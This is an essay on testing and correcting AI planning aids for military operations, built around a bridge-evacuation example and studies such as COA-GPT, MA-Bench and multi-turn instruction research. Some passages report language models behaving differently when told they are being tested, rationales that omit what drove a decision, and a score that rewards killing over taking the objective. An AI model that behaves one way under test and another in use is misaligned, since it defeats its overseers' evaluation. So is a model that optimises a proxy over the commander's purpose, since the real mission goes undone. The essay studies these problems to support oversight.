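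Checklists remind people of things they know but forget under pressure. Gil, Hoffman and Tate, in *Domain-Specific Criteria to Direct and Evaluate Planning Systems*, compiled one for evacuating civilians, which they hoped software would eventually use to compare courses of action. It has 23 factors, each with questions such as whether weather could delay the operation, whether the terrain helps or hinders it, and whether tides are a problem. None of the questions is about the depth of a river, but an officer answering those about weather and terrain would have a fair chance of thinking of it. Answering a weather question might also reveal a mismatch between a sensor and the weather, like the one in DASH-2, a US Air Force experiment with AI-drafted plans.

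But whoever writes a checklist also assumes that the factors left off it can be ignored. Gil and colleagues list another 16 factors that planners don't normally consider in evacuations, among them fuel, sustainment, and political, economic and social conditions. Leaving these out is probably sensible for a one-night crossing, but it would look like a mistake if the buses on the far bank ran out of diesel.

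A second reader can find assumptions that the planners missed. Dewar recommends handing over the list with a note saying that it contains all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which invites the reader to add something obvious. He says that planners have found some of their most critical hidden assumptions this way. Marshall suggests using a red team, a group whose job is to challenge the plan. He also shows how many assumptions an outsider might find in a commander's own intent. For example, an order to evacuate civilians from collection points assumes that the civilians can get there.

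The second reader could be another model, but Wu's results give only modest support for this. Under lenient scoring, the better model found 75% of the assumptions alone, and the two models combined found 82%. Under strict scoring, combining them raised F1 by less than 0.01. The pair found more kinds of assumption but was hardly better at identifying the actual decision.

Changing the inputs relies less on imagination. Marshall's matrix includes the question of whether a small change in an input would make a large difference, and staff can test this directly with an aid that plans in seconds. If the plan is the same with 500 or 700 evacuees, they don't need to confirm the figure of 600. If the plan fails when the engineers are ten minutes late, they should call the engineers to check their timing.

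The ford is harder to test this way because the aid's terrain data has no water level to change. But the staff can delete the ford from the map and run the aid again. If no company then reaches the far bank, the plan depends on the ford, and the staff can learn this without having to think of floods, mines or a washed-out track. For a map with 15 roads, crossings and other features, deleting each one in turn takes 15 runs, and deleting them in pairs takes another 105. If the aid uses a language model, the staff should repeat each run several times, since the plan may change by chance.

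Deletion works only for things that are in the aid's model. The bridge plan also assumes that 600 frightened people will agree to leave their homes and walk across a river in the dark. No feature on the map represents that assumption, and the person most likely to question it is someone who has talked to the residents.

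## What can be learned by questioning a plan?

An officer who doubts a plan will usually ask about the part that looks wrong. Officers can ask a planning aid four main kinds of question, and each calls for a different kind of answer.

| Question | At the bridge | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why this step? | Why close the bridge? | The goal or later step that the closure serves |
| Why this rather than that? | Why close it rather than keep one lane open? | The best plan with a lane open, next to the original |
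| What if a fact changes? | What if there are 900 evacuees? | A new plan for 900 |
| What would make the plan fail? | How late can the engineers be? | The latest arrival time at which the plan still works |

*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) gives a similar list for planning software and adds questions that come up during execution, such as why a unit needs a new plan. It warns against answers that state the obvious, such as that a step brought the goal closer. That answer is obvious only if the person and the software have the same goal. An officer who traced every step of the closed-bridge plan to the goal it serves would find the misreading, because some steps protect the bridge and others hold the banks, but none gets anybody across.

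A bare "why?" is also ambiguous. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) cite the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything. Similarly, an aid asked why it closed the bridge might answer that barriers need fewer troops than searches, without explaining why either was needed.

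A contrastive question avoids this by naming the alternative, as in "why this rather than that?" *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) calls the alternative the foil. People seem to ask such questions naturally. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans for three problems, and about 90% of the 168 questions the participants asked were contrastive, although they often left the foil unstated.

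### Solving the problem again

A symbolic planner can answer a contrastive question by making a second plan. In the procedure that Krarup and colleagues built:

1. The user picks something in the plan and names an alternative.
2. The software turns the alternative into a constraint, a condition that the new plan must meet, and adds it to the original problem.
3. The same planner solves the changed problem.
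4. A separate program checks that the new plan also solves the original problem.
5. The software shows the two plans side by side, with their differences and costs.
6. The user stops there or asks another question about either plan.

In the bridge example, the planner's goal had two lines, one for the bridge and one for the banks. Suppose the planner also tries to use as few soldier-hours as possible. An officer asks why it closed the bridge rather than keep one lane open, and the software adds a constraint that one lane must stay open from 02:00 to 06:00. The constraint needs the times because, as Fox and colleagues point out, a planner may include a step that a person asks for and then undo it. Without them, it could open the lane at 02:00 and close it a minute later.

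The invented results below include a second question, which asks why the evacuees don't cross.

| | Original plan | One lane open | Evacuees must cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge intact at 06:00 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both banks held at 06:00 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Soldier-hours | 240 | 330 | 410 |
| Evacuees on the far bank | 0 | 0 | 600 |

Keeping a lane open takes 90 more soldier-hours because troops have to watch it, yet nobody walks across. Moving 600 people would take more work without helping satisfy either line of the goal, so the planner leaves them where they are. An officer who expected the extra troops to get people across will see that the crossing has no value in the planner's goal.

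The second question makes the crossing a constraint. The planner can meet it and still satisfy both original lines, so a conflict with something more important can't explain why the plan left out the evacuation. The plan left it out because the goal never included it.

Other faults would give different answers. The optimiser that gave evacuees too little weight would find a plan that keeps a lane open and gets 600 people across, but would score it just below the plan that closes the bridge. The officer would then know that the optimiser gives the evacuees some weight, but not enough. If the planner's goal wrongly banned civilians from the bridge, the planner would find no plan with evacuees crossing, because this procedure only adds conditions and so would leave the ban in place.

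Krarup and colleagues note as a shortcoming that their method can't guarantee that the user's suggestion serves a purpose in the new plan. But the open lane reveals the misreading because it serves no purpose.

The procedure requires the officer and the planner to share a vocabulary. If the planner's model contains no evacuees, the software can't turn a question about them into a constraint. The officer can still learn from this that the model leaves out evacuees, as long as the software reports the failure instead of answering a similar question.

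A staff could usually get answers quickly. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 constrained problems from standard test problems, and the median extra planning time for each test problem was under four seconds. But the planner failed to solve 86 of the 840 within the time limit, which was usually three minutes. It did worst on questions about why a step was in the plan, failing on 30 of 120, and these were the questions people had asked most. "No plan found" may therefore mean only that the planner ran out of time.

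### What the user studies tested

No published study seems to have tested whether contrastive questions help people discover that a planner has the wrong goal, and the existing studies measure something easier.

Krarup and colleagues had 20 volunteers question a plan for warehouse robots. Half saw the two plans with the differences and costs highlighted, and their median response was "somewhat agree" that the explanations were satisfying. The other half saw no highlighting and were neutral. Everyone could ask contrastive questions, so the study shows that people like highlighting but not whether the questions helped them find errors.

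Another kind of tool answers "why is this not satisfied?" by listing what the user would have to give up to satisfy it. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) reports a tiny trial with six planning researchers. The three who could ask such questions all scored 9. Of the three who couldn't, two averaged 8.5 and one gave up early.

In a much larger study of this approach, *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon by choosing among 19 goals, many of which conflicted. Half could question the plan in their own words through a language model, and half picked questions from templates. The two groups scored almost the same, 20.8 and 20.5 out of a possible 27. The language model classified 91 of a sample of 100 questions correctly.

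Thinking of questions was harder. People in a pilot study had struggled with it, so the researchers added a feature that suggested questions, and 62% of the questions in the language-model group came from it. Relying on such a feature would be a weakness in a planning aid, because its suggestions were based on the goals the system already had and on the conversation so far. It would be unlikely to suggest asking about evacuees if the goal omitted them. The participants also knew how much each goal was worth and were looking for the best combination, whereas a staff looking for a misreading has to notice a goal that isn't on the list.

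### When person and planner have different models

A plan that surprises a competent officer may mean that the officer and the planner understand the problem differently. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) builds a theory of explanation on this idea, in which a model consists of the starting situation, the available actions and the goal. In the paper's example, a robot tucks in its arm before it moves. This looks like a wasted step to anyone who doesn't know that the robot would otherwise topple over, so the explanation is the missing fact that moving requires a tucked arm.

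More formally, let *H* be the person's model and *π* the planner's plan. The software looks for the smallest set of changes *E* such that

cost of *π* in (*H* + *E*) = lowest cost of any plan in (*H* + *E*)

After these changes, the plan looks like the best one available. It may not need to be the best, however. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans.

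In the bridge example, the commander's model has a third goal line that the planner's lacks. The smallest explanation of the closed bridge would be "the evacuees do not have to cross", which no commander would accept. Under the theory, however, this sentence corrects the commander, because every change moves the person's model toward the planner's. Chakraborti and colleagues also allow the person to negotiate a change to the planner's model instead. A staff could adopt a simple rule that the commander is right if the models differ about the goal, and that somebody checks the fact if they differ about one.

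A bigger difficulty is that the method assumes the software already has an accurate copy of the person's model. An aid with an accurate record of the commander's goal could simply plan for it. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the assumption unrealistic in its own field and uses the user's question to have a language model predict how the user's model differs from the robot's. In a planning aid, that prediction could repeat the original misreading.

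Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the theory in a follow-up. First, 22 people explained a robot's routes to a teammate who had an out-of-date map. When the researchers asked for as little information as possible, most explanations took the minimal form that the theory predicts. Then 27 people judged whether routes on 12 maps were the best available or just workable. Those who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly judged correctly. People evidently understand this kind of explanation when the plan is sound. However, only the maps differed, never the goals, and none of the routes was wrong, so the study can't show whether people would reject a plan that served the wrong purpose.

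Mechergui and Sreedharan reversed the method to recover a goal that the user left out. In *Goal Alignment* (2023), they argue that asking "are you sure you only need this?" is bound to fail because people don't think to mention what they can't imagine going differently. Someone ordering tea, for example, doesn't specify that it should contain water. Their software instead asks the person for a plan, infers the outcome the person expects, and looks for the unstated goal in that outcome.

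For the bridge, the commander might sketch a night in which the engineers search the span, a company crosses, and the evacuees follow, with the last of them over by 05:00. In the end state, 600 people are on the far bank and the engineers are still at the bridge. Neither fact is in the aid's goal, so the aid asks whether each one matters. The commander says only the first does. The sketch doesn't have to be workable, because it shows where he wants the evacuees to be even if the company can't cross when he thinks it can.

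Sometimes fixing the goal isn't enough. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) describes cases in which no objective would produce what the user expects, because the user is mistaken about how the world works. If the commander wrongly believes that the bridge can carry buses, he needs to know that it can't.

### Rerunning a language model

A language model that drafts plans on its own has no separate goal to constrain. An officer can ask why it closed the bridge, but the same model writes the answer, and models often omit what influenced them. Asking "why not keep a lane open?" also hints at what the officer wants. The model may agree at once and rewrite the plan, and the officer still won't know what went wrong the first time.

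Rerunning the aid with a changed input gives stronger evidence than its rationale does, because it is an experiment. The staff changes only one thing in the order, starts a fresh session and compares the plans. If the aid opens the bridge whenever the order mentions evacuees and closes it otherwise, the evacuees affect the plan, even if the rationale doesn't mention them. If it closes the bridge either way, they don't affect that decision.

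*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) shows that varying the facts of a scenario can reveal which ones most affect a model's answers, without asking the model to name them. Chupilkin asked 20 current models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, and set each of five facts to high or low: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model answered all 32 combinations ten times. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models.

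A staff could vary five facts about the bridge in the same way, such as whether there are evacuees and whether anyone has reported saboteurs. Ten runs of each of the 32 combinations would make 320 runs. Each fact is present in half the runs and absent in the other half, so every run helps to estimate the effect of every fact. At 30 seconds each, the runs would take 2 hours 40 minutes one after another. A battalion with ninety minutes would have to run them in parallel or test fewer facts.

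Repetition is necessary because the same input can produce different plans. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that the recommendations of all five models tested varied far more than differences in wording could explain. Those models are old, but Richard, Frase and colleagues still expect two staffs to get different plans when they give the same system the same problem (*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, 2026).

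Suppose an aid closes the bridge in 80% of runs whatever the order says about evacuees. If a staff runs it once with each of two wordings, the results will still differ 32% of the time, and the staff could easily mistake this for an effect of the wording. Even 8 closures out of 10 with one wording and 4 out of 10 with the other is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 17% of the time. With 16 out of 20 and 8 out of 20, that probability falls to about 2%.

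The staff also has to choose which inputs to change, and it can miss a cause when another cause would produce the same result. If a report of saboteurs and the model's usual interpretation of "secure" would each be enough to close the bridge, deleting the report won't change the plan, and the staff might wrongly conclude that the report didn't matter. Changing several inputs together helps when both causes are in the order, but the staff can't delete a habit that the model learned in training.

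Staff can add conflicting information as well as remove facts. *WARBENCH* (2026) did this with 136 military scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, scored 0.84 out of 1 for decision quality on the original scenarios and 0.48 when 40% of the intelligence was contradictory. In the bridge example, one report could describe the ford as knee-deep and another as chest-deep. The staff would want the aid to point out the conflict, and should worry if it uses the convenient report without mentioning the other.

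Chupilkin's study also shows that telling models they are being tested can change their answers. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the models' average willingness to start a war from about 21 to 7. It also changed their apparent priorities, and civilian victims became the largest factor for 12 models. Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were deceptive. But an aid that can detect a test may weigh evacuees more heavily during the test than in normal use, so test inputs should look like ordinary orders and reports.

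### A situation report probe for an aid

Shattuck and Woods's method for testing company commanders needs only a few changes to test an AI planning aid. As in the original method, the commander first records the acceptable responses, but also gives a reason for each. The aid then receives the order, the plan and the situation report in a new session, and recommends what the battalion should do and why. A scorer who doesn't know whether a person or an aid wrote the response judges the action and the reason together.

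Suppose 80 extra civilians walk out of the town at 03:00, and the commander records "keep the crossing open, because I want nobody left on the near bank". The aid scores a match if it keeps the crossing open for this reason, but scores nothing if it does so only because it misread the report. If the aid proposes something the commander didn't list, such as ferrying the 80 across by boat, the commander decides whether it serves the purpose.

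The staff can check the aid's stated reason with a twin probe, a second report that is identical except that brigade trucks are already collecting the 80 from the near bank. The commander records in advance that the battalion may close the bridge in this case. An aid that responds to the purpose should treat the two reports differently. If it gives the same answer to both, its stated reason about clearing the near bank probably had little to do with its decision.

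Probes also help with a problem that Richard and colleagues raise about testing command systems. When an aid changes its priorities during an operation, observers cannot tell whether it has taken in new intelligence or misread the intent. In a probe, the staff write the new intelligence themselves, so they can check whether it justifies the change. If nothing in it does, a misreading is the more likely explanation.

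No published study seems to have run this exact test. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, is probably the closest. It tested 20 models on ten fictional crises. For each crisis, the models received ten to twelve planning documents and had to write a mission analysis. Experts had already written 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the answers. In one crisis, the order is to protect civilians now and to prepare plans for regime change in case a later decision calls for them, and a good analysis has to keep these two tasks separate.

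The best model got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of 16 models, performance depended on how much they had to infer:

| Where the answer was | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 58% |
| Spread over several documents | 49% |
| Not stated, so the model had to infer it | 33% |

The models met 66% of the requirements about the higher headquarters' mission and intent, but only 38% of those about the decisions the commander would face later. A situation report probe tests something closer to the ability to identify those decisions. At least 60% of the failures were omissions, which is a good reason to record the expected answer before reading the aid's text, since an omission leaves no false sentence to notice.

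Unlike a probe, *MA-Bench* takes its answer key from a group of experts, and experts disagree. When four planners graded the same answers, their agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For validation, the answers should come from the commander whose intent is in question. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also had no analyses by human staffs to compare with the models', so the 62% can't show whether an aid does better or worse than officers.

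Research on medical triage shows how much the answer key can depend on who writes it. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents emergencies with no single right answer and labels each choice by the values it reflects, such as risk aversion or fairness. A model passes if its choice fits the values it was told to follow. *ALIGN* (2025) uses the same scenarios, including one with an injured thief and a less badly hurt person who had tried to stop the thief. The model normally treated the thief first, but it treated the other person first when its instructions gave weight to moral merit. Two commanders could likewise want different responses to the same report, so an aid's answer could be right for only one of them.

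The scoring should also cover the order's constraints. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) tested four small models on ten commands, and some of the outputs did what the user asked but broke a standing rule. An aid that gets the 80 civilians across by sending troops into a forbidden area shouldn't count as a match.

### How many probes?

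Suppose a staff wants to know whether an aid matches the commander's intent 80% of the time or only 50%, roughly the rate at which battalion commanders accepted their subordinates' responses. A reasonable test can use as few as 18 independent probes, with 13 matches as the pass mark. An aid with a true rate of 50% would pass about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 80% would pass about 87% of the time. Comparing two aids with those rates takes about 39 probes each, because both results are uncertain.

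These figures assume that the probes are independent, which they won't be if they all depend on one order. With six probes per order and a *ρ* of 0.2, the correction used earlier for the officers doubles the number needed to 36, spread over six orders. Running the same probe ten times doesn't count as ten probes, because it shows how steady the aid's answer is but not how the aid would handle a different event.

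The aid could answer 36 probes in minutes, but the commander has to think about each one first. That would take three hours at five minutes per probe, so the full set is better suited to a training exercise. During a ninety-minute planning session, a commander might manage three. An aid with a 50% match rate would pass all three one time in eight, and an aid with an 80% rate would fail at least one almost half the time. Three probes are therefore weak evidence of how good the aid is in general, although a single failure may still reveal that it has misread something in the current plan.

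The results can also go out of date. Richard and colleagues point out that a system with memory can change its behavior without a new software version. A staff that relies on such an aid would have to retest it periodically with new situation reports, since the old ones and their answers may by then be in its memory.

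## Does revising a plan with the aid bring it closer to the intent?

When questions or a probe expose a misreading, the staff still has to have the aid revise the plan. Telling the aid what to change usually fixes the problem the staff named, but the plan can still have the wrong purpose even after every step has improved.

In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a machine take turns proposing, changing and constraining the plan. This approach was a response to a complaint about software that took in a problem and returned a finished solution. Myers, in *Abductive Completion of Plan Sketches*, noted that users in many fields wanted to influence the solutions. Myers, Jarvis and colleagues (2004), in *Plan Authoring Based on Sketches, Advice and Templates*, called users' lack of control a major obstacle to the military and commercial use of AI planners.

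### Two older tools

PASSAT, which SRI International in California developed with special operations in mind, gave planners a lot of control. As Myers, Jarvis and colleagues explain in *Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT*, the planner decides how to break down a task. He or she can apply a stored template, write the subtasks by hand, sketch a partial solution for the software to complete, or drop the task. The software checks constraints and keeps an agenda of unfinished decisions. The planner can override any constraint, for instance if newer information has made it irrelevant.

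PASSAT also accepts "advice", a standing rule such as using no more than three landing zones. It checks for changes, by a person or the software, that would break the rule. At the bridge, the commander would have to think of the rule "keep one lane open from 02:00 to 06:00" and could then enter it, and PASSAT would warn the staff if a later edit closed the lane.

Wolverton (2004) warned in *Prioritizing Planning Decisions in Real-World Plan Authoring* that handing decisions back to planners could overwhelm them with choices.

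The Army tool CADET took the opposite approach, expanding a commander's concept for the operation, typically 2 to 20 high-level tasks, into as many as 500 detailed actions in about 20 seconds. Officers then edit the result. In *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016) explain that they played down turn-taking because it was slow and researchers still understood it poorly. Users could step through a plan about ten tasks at a time, but they typically did so only a few times before they trusted the tool and had it generate everything at once. A staff that counts on step-by-step review to catch misreadings can expect its officers to stop doing it once they trust the aid.

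Kott and colleagues took schedules that human staffs had written for five brigade scenarios from past Army exercises, and had CADET produce its own from the same concepts. A retired officer then changed or deleted no more than 2–3% of CADET's entries. To hide which was which, the researchers made a second copy of every schedule in the other's style, adding spelling mistakes to CADET's and tidying up the humans'. Nine officers each graded four schedules without knowing where they came from.

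CADET's schedules averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the human ones 4.4. Each CADET schedule took about 0.4 person-hours, against an estimated 16 for a human staff, which is a large saving even if the estimate is well off. It is less certain that the schedules were similar in quality. With a standard deviation of about 2 and 18 reviews on each side, the 95% margin on the difference is roughly ±1.3 points, so either side's schedules could have been a full point better.

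The experiment is mostly evidence about verification. The officers graded each schedule on correctness and feasibility, on completeness, and against typical Army work, but not on whether it served the commander's intent. They had the concept in front of them, so they could have marked down a schedule that ignored it. But people had written that concept, so CADET had little opportunity to misread the purpose of the operation.

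### COA-GPT

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a US Army Research Laboratory system in which a language model both drafts a plan from a written mission and revises it when the commander types a comment. The system used GPT-4 Turbo, or GPT-4 with vision when the input included a map image. Both models are now very old, but the experiment's design matters more here than their skill.

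The researchers tested it in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. The mission was to move a force across a river by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and "ultimately seize" an objective called Lion East. The force had 16 units and the enemy had 17. COA-GPT gave each friendly unit one order at the start, either to move to a point and fight anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit. The unit followed that order until the battle ended.

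Each version of the system produced five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times. They then gave two rounds of feedback, worded the same for every plan. The first comment was "Make sure both our aviation units directly engage the enemy aviation unit." In the second, they told COA-GPT to send only the scout unit to control one of the bridges, and to split the remaining units, except aviation, into two groups that would move toward the enemy's two artillery units.

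Feedback raised the average score and narrowed the spread of scores. Even without it, the text-only version beat earlier AI systems on average, including one trained on 112,000 simulated battles. The best version with feedback scored 3.4% below a human expert. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because its units couldn't adapt once the battle started, whereas the expert controlled units throughout.

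Under the correction used earlier for the officers, the 50 runs per version count as little more than five observations. Each of the five plans was run ten times, but the game is mostly deterministic, so those ten runs were almost identical and nearly all the variation came from differences between the plans.

### A high score without the objective

Goecks and Waytowich conclude that COA-GPT develops plans aligned with the commander's intent. Their score adds 10 points for each unit that advances over a bridge and each enemy unit neutralized, and subtracts 10 for each unit that retreats over a bridge and each friendly unit lost. They list no points for seizing Lion East.

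The enemy's ground units defended the river crossings, while the objective was about 130 map units beyond the nearest bridge. A force could therefore win the battle at the river and stop there. Here are invented results for two such plans, leaving out any points for aircraft that fly across:

| | Stops after the battle | Goes on to Lion East |
|---|---|---|
| 14 ground units cross | +140 | +140 |
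| 17 enemy units neutralized | +170 | +170 |
| Friendly losses | 4 units, −40 | 5 units, −50 |
| Objective | Not seized, 0 | Seized, 0 |
| Total | 270 | 260 |

The second plan loses one more unit because part of the force keeps advancing during the fighting. It scores lower even though it is the only plan that accomplishes the mission.

Goecks and Waytowich report the score and the losses on each side, but not how often any plan took the objective, so the 3.4% gap can't show whether COA-GPT did its assigned mission almost as well as the expert. The score is a proxy goal that counts the loss of one friendly unit as equal to the loss of one enemy unit, a rate many commanders would reject if someone stated it to them.

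Armies have made this mistake without AI. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, compares reliance on such metrics to the American body count in Vietnam. Units inflated the count to please their superiors, and a later study found that only 2% of American commanders thought it an effective measure of success. *WARBENCH* also warns that optimizing for enemy casualties or captured ground risks repeating old errors about attrition.

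### What the feedback changed

Together, the two comments assign every unit in the force. Two aviation units attack the enemy aviation, one scout unit holds a bridge, and the remaining 13 units head for the artillery. Since each unit gets only one order, a plan that followed both comments exactly would send nobody to Lion East, unless an artillery unit happened to be there. The revisions could have raised the score while removing the last part of the mission.

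They are also weak evidence of how a commander would correct a misreading. The comments' fixed wording made the comparison between versions fair, but nobody was responding to what was wrong with a particular plan. The second comment is almost a plan in itself, so some of the improvement probably came from the researchers' knowledge of the scenario. Five plans revised using the same detailed instructions will become more alike whether the instructions are good or bad, which is enough to explain the narrower spread.

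The experiment does show that a language model could turn a typed comment into new orders for the right units. Inferring the commander's purpose from that comment is harder. A companion paper from the same laboratory, *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), lists inferring human intentions from feedback as an open problem for tasks such as developing courses of action.

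COA-GPT's output format makes this kind of failure harder to see. It has no field for assumptions, and it requires an overview explaining why the plan is feasible, acceptable and suitable, where "suitable" means that the plan can accomplish the mission. Every plan therefore comes with an explanation of why it should work. In one sample, the overview describes a concentrated attack to seize Lion East. An officer who reads this may not check whether any unit has orders to go there.

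### Corrections that miss or come undone

Reviewers can correct only what they notice, and a detailed plan is hard to read. CADET presented its plans in the standard Army format, a table of who does what and when, and users still had trouble following them. Kott and colleagues suspect that such a table is a good shorthand for one's own thinking but doesn't explain someone else's well. In the bridge example, an officer might notice the risky ford and have the aid move the company to the bridge. This improves the plan, but the officer has used a round of revision without noticing that no evacuees cross.

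A new instruction can also displace an old one. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models conversations in which a user adds requirements at different points, then checked whether the final answer met all of them. In the half of the benchmark that a program can score, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 48.4% of tasks, and the average was 25.1%. Most models succeeded only about a third as often with three requirements as with one. Conversation length, from four to ten turns, made no detectable difference, and models broke early requirements no more often than recent ones.

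These requirements were fussy, such as using certain keywords an exact number of times, and newer models have come out since. The percentages won't apply to battle plans, but the pattern probably matters more. It suggests that a staff should worry less about how long ago it gave an instruction than about how many instructions the aid has to satisfy at once.

Asking the aid to repeat its instructions is a poor check. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models a lasting rule and tested them after 3 to 12 turns. Models followed the rule while completing the task about 90% of the time at every conversation length. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still state the rule. An aid might correctly report that one lane must stay open and then close it in the next draft.

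Results ranged from 62.4% to 100% across models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst, though it came first in Xu and colleagues' test, so a good result on one benchmark is little guarantee of reliability on another. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), the model also reported an out-of-date price after a user had revised the price several times, because its own earlier replies still contained the old one. Similarly, a commander at the bridge might move the deadline to 05:00 and get a third draft that still has 06:00.

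One remedy, suggested by PASSAT's standing advice, is for the staff to keep its instructions in a separate list and check every new draft against all of them, preferably with software where a rule is precise enough. This catches a lane that a new draft closes again, but misses any requirement left off the list.

### The pull of the first draft

People tend to stay close to whatever they see first, which psychologists call anchoring. An officer who starts from a draft that closes the bridge may spend the available rounds of revision on better barriers and guard shifts. No one seems to have published a measurement of how strongly AI drafts anchor military staffs.

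There is good evidence that a model's early drafts affect its later ones. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions for tasks such as coding and math into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, average performance was 90% when the model got the whole instruction at once and 65% when it got the pieces over several turns. The models tended to guess the missing details, answer too early and then rely on those answers.

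Some further tests help to locate the problem. These are GPT-4o's results on four kinds of task:

| How the model received the request | Score |
|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 93.0% |
| All at once, as a list of the pieces | 90.9% |
| In pieces, with the full list repeated at the end | 76.6% |
| In pieces | 59.1% |

The last user message contains the same list in the second and third rows, so the 14-point difference comes from the earlier conversation, including the model's own premature answers. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) supports this reading, since deleting a model's past replies partly restored its performance on math problems. After several rounds of changes, a staff should probably write out the corrected order in full and give it to the aid in a new session.

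The effect persists in stronger models. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that GPT-5.2's score fell from 92.7% to 48.5% when a request arrived in pieces. Adding a second model that rewrote the conversation as one complete request before GPT-5.2 attempted it raised the score to 72.6%, recovering a bit more than half of the loss. With an older model, summarizing the conversation or storing facts about the user in a memory system barely helped.

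Liu and colleagues argue that the cause is missing information, which no larger model could supply. That is true when a commander never mentions the evacuees. It explains their own experiment less convincingly, because the simulated user eventually reveals every piece of information unless the model solves the task first. Their result seems to show that models use information badly when it arrives after they have begun answering. If the harm comes from committing to an answer before the request is complete, it can happen by the second turn, which would also explain why Xu and colleagues found no effect of conversation length.

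### Asking before drafting

The aid could avoid a bad first draft by asking a clarifying question. Liu and colleagues think models guess instead because their training rewards helpful answers and often penalizes evasive ones, and because most users want an answer immediately. A military staff should be more willing to accept questions from the aid, since its doctrine already tells officers to ask when an order is unclear.

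Having the aid ask questions solves only part of the problem. In Laban and colleagues' early trials, the models often asked about details that the user was about to reveal, yet performance in the main experiment still dropped sharply. But nobody had told the models that the request was incomplete, so an aid instructed to ask before drafting might do better. The larger problem is that an aid asks only about gaps it recognizes. If it takes "secure" to mean "close", it has no reason to ask. Huang and colleagues' agents had the same problem with missing constraints.

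A commander also has time for only a few questions. The aid could choose them by drafting a plan for each possible answer and asking only when the plans differ. It probably wouldn't need to ask whether 600 or 620 people are coming, but it should ask whether the bridge must be open to civilians during the night, because that changes almost the whole plan. The commander's answer might well include the purpose that the aid had missed.

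### Correcting the plan or the goal

Suppose the officer finally notices that nobody crosses the bridge because the plan keeps it closed. He can either correct the plan by writing "open one lane at 02:00" or correct the aid's statement of the goal by adding that 600 evacuees must be on the far bank by 06:00.

The first correction does not change the goal. The aid may still open the lane without arranging for anyone to use it, as in the earlier example. If a report of saboteurs arrives at 01:00 and the aid replans, nothing in the goal requires it to keep the lane open. The second correction makes the aid plan the search, the marshalling and the carrying parties too, and this requirement still applies when the situation changes.

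Liu and colleagues' experiment is the best available evidence for correcting the goal, since rewriting the request helped without any change to the answers themselves. However, the experiment didn't compare rewriting the request with editing the answers, and its tasks had clear right answers. Experience with CADET also suggests correcting the goal. When CADET produced a plan that broke a time limit or ran out of supplies, the fault was often in the commander's original concept, and editing the detailed schedule would have left that fault in place. The designers of the Strategy Development Assistant also preferred changing an assumption to overriding a recommendation.

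Correcting a goal can change the entire plan, so the staff may have to review it all again. CADET could regenerate 500 actions in 20 seconds, faster than a staff can read them. The new plan may also contain new mistakes in parts the staff had already approved. Goal corrections therefore create the least extra work in the first round, before anyone has studied the details.

When the aid has the right goal, it is better to edit the plan than to restate the purpose. The slow search point needs a second lane, and restating the purpose won't add one. Editing is also better when an officer knows something local, such as a gate that the aid's map doesn't show, or accepts a particular risk for one night. For this reason, CADET's designers let it finish plans that broke constraints. They found that users could often resolve the problem with knowledge the software lacked, and that users did this best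 when they could see the whole plan.

The officer can decide which kind of correction to make by finishing the sentence "change this because...". "Open a lane because the evacuees have to cross" gives a reason that belongs in the goal. "Add a search lane because the queue is too slow" describes a fault in the plan. "Avoid the ford because it is too deep" corrects an assumption, and the aid should record it as one so that it doesn't send another company there later.

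Officers in a hurry will often leave out the reason. An aid could then suggest one, much as Myers's early planner inferred a user's possible goals from a partial plan before completing it. After an officer opens the lane, the aid might ask whether the goal should include getting the evacuees across. It should wait for an answer before changing anything, since the officer may want the lane only for ambulances.

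If there is time for only one more round before the orders go out, the staff may have to edit the plan even when the goal is wrong. The officer should then also add the reason to the order. The company at the bridge will need it if the plan fails at 03:00, and the aid will need it if somebody asks for a new plan.

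## Do simulations and expert reviewers catch a misreading?

Before issuing orders, a staff can run its revised plan in a simulation or have experienced officers review it. Both methods can expose a plan that won't work, but a workable plan may pass both even if it serves the wrong purpose. The published results of the main public trials of planning aids include figures on whether plans would work, but none on whether they served the commander's intent.

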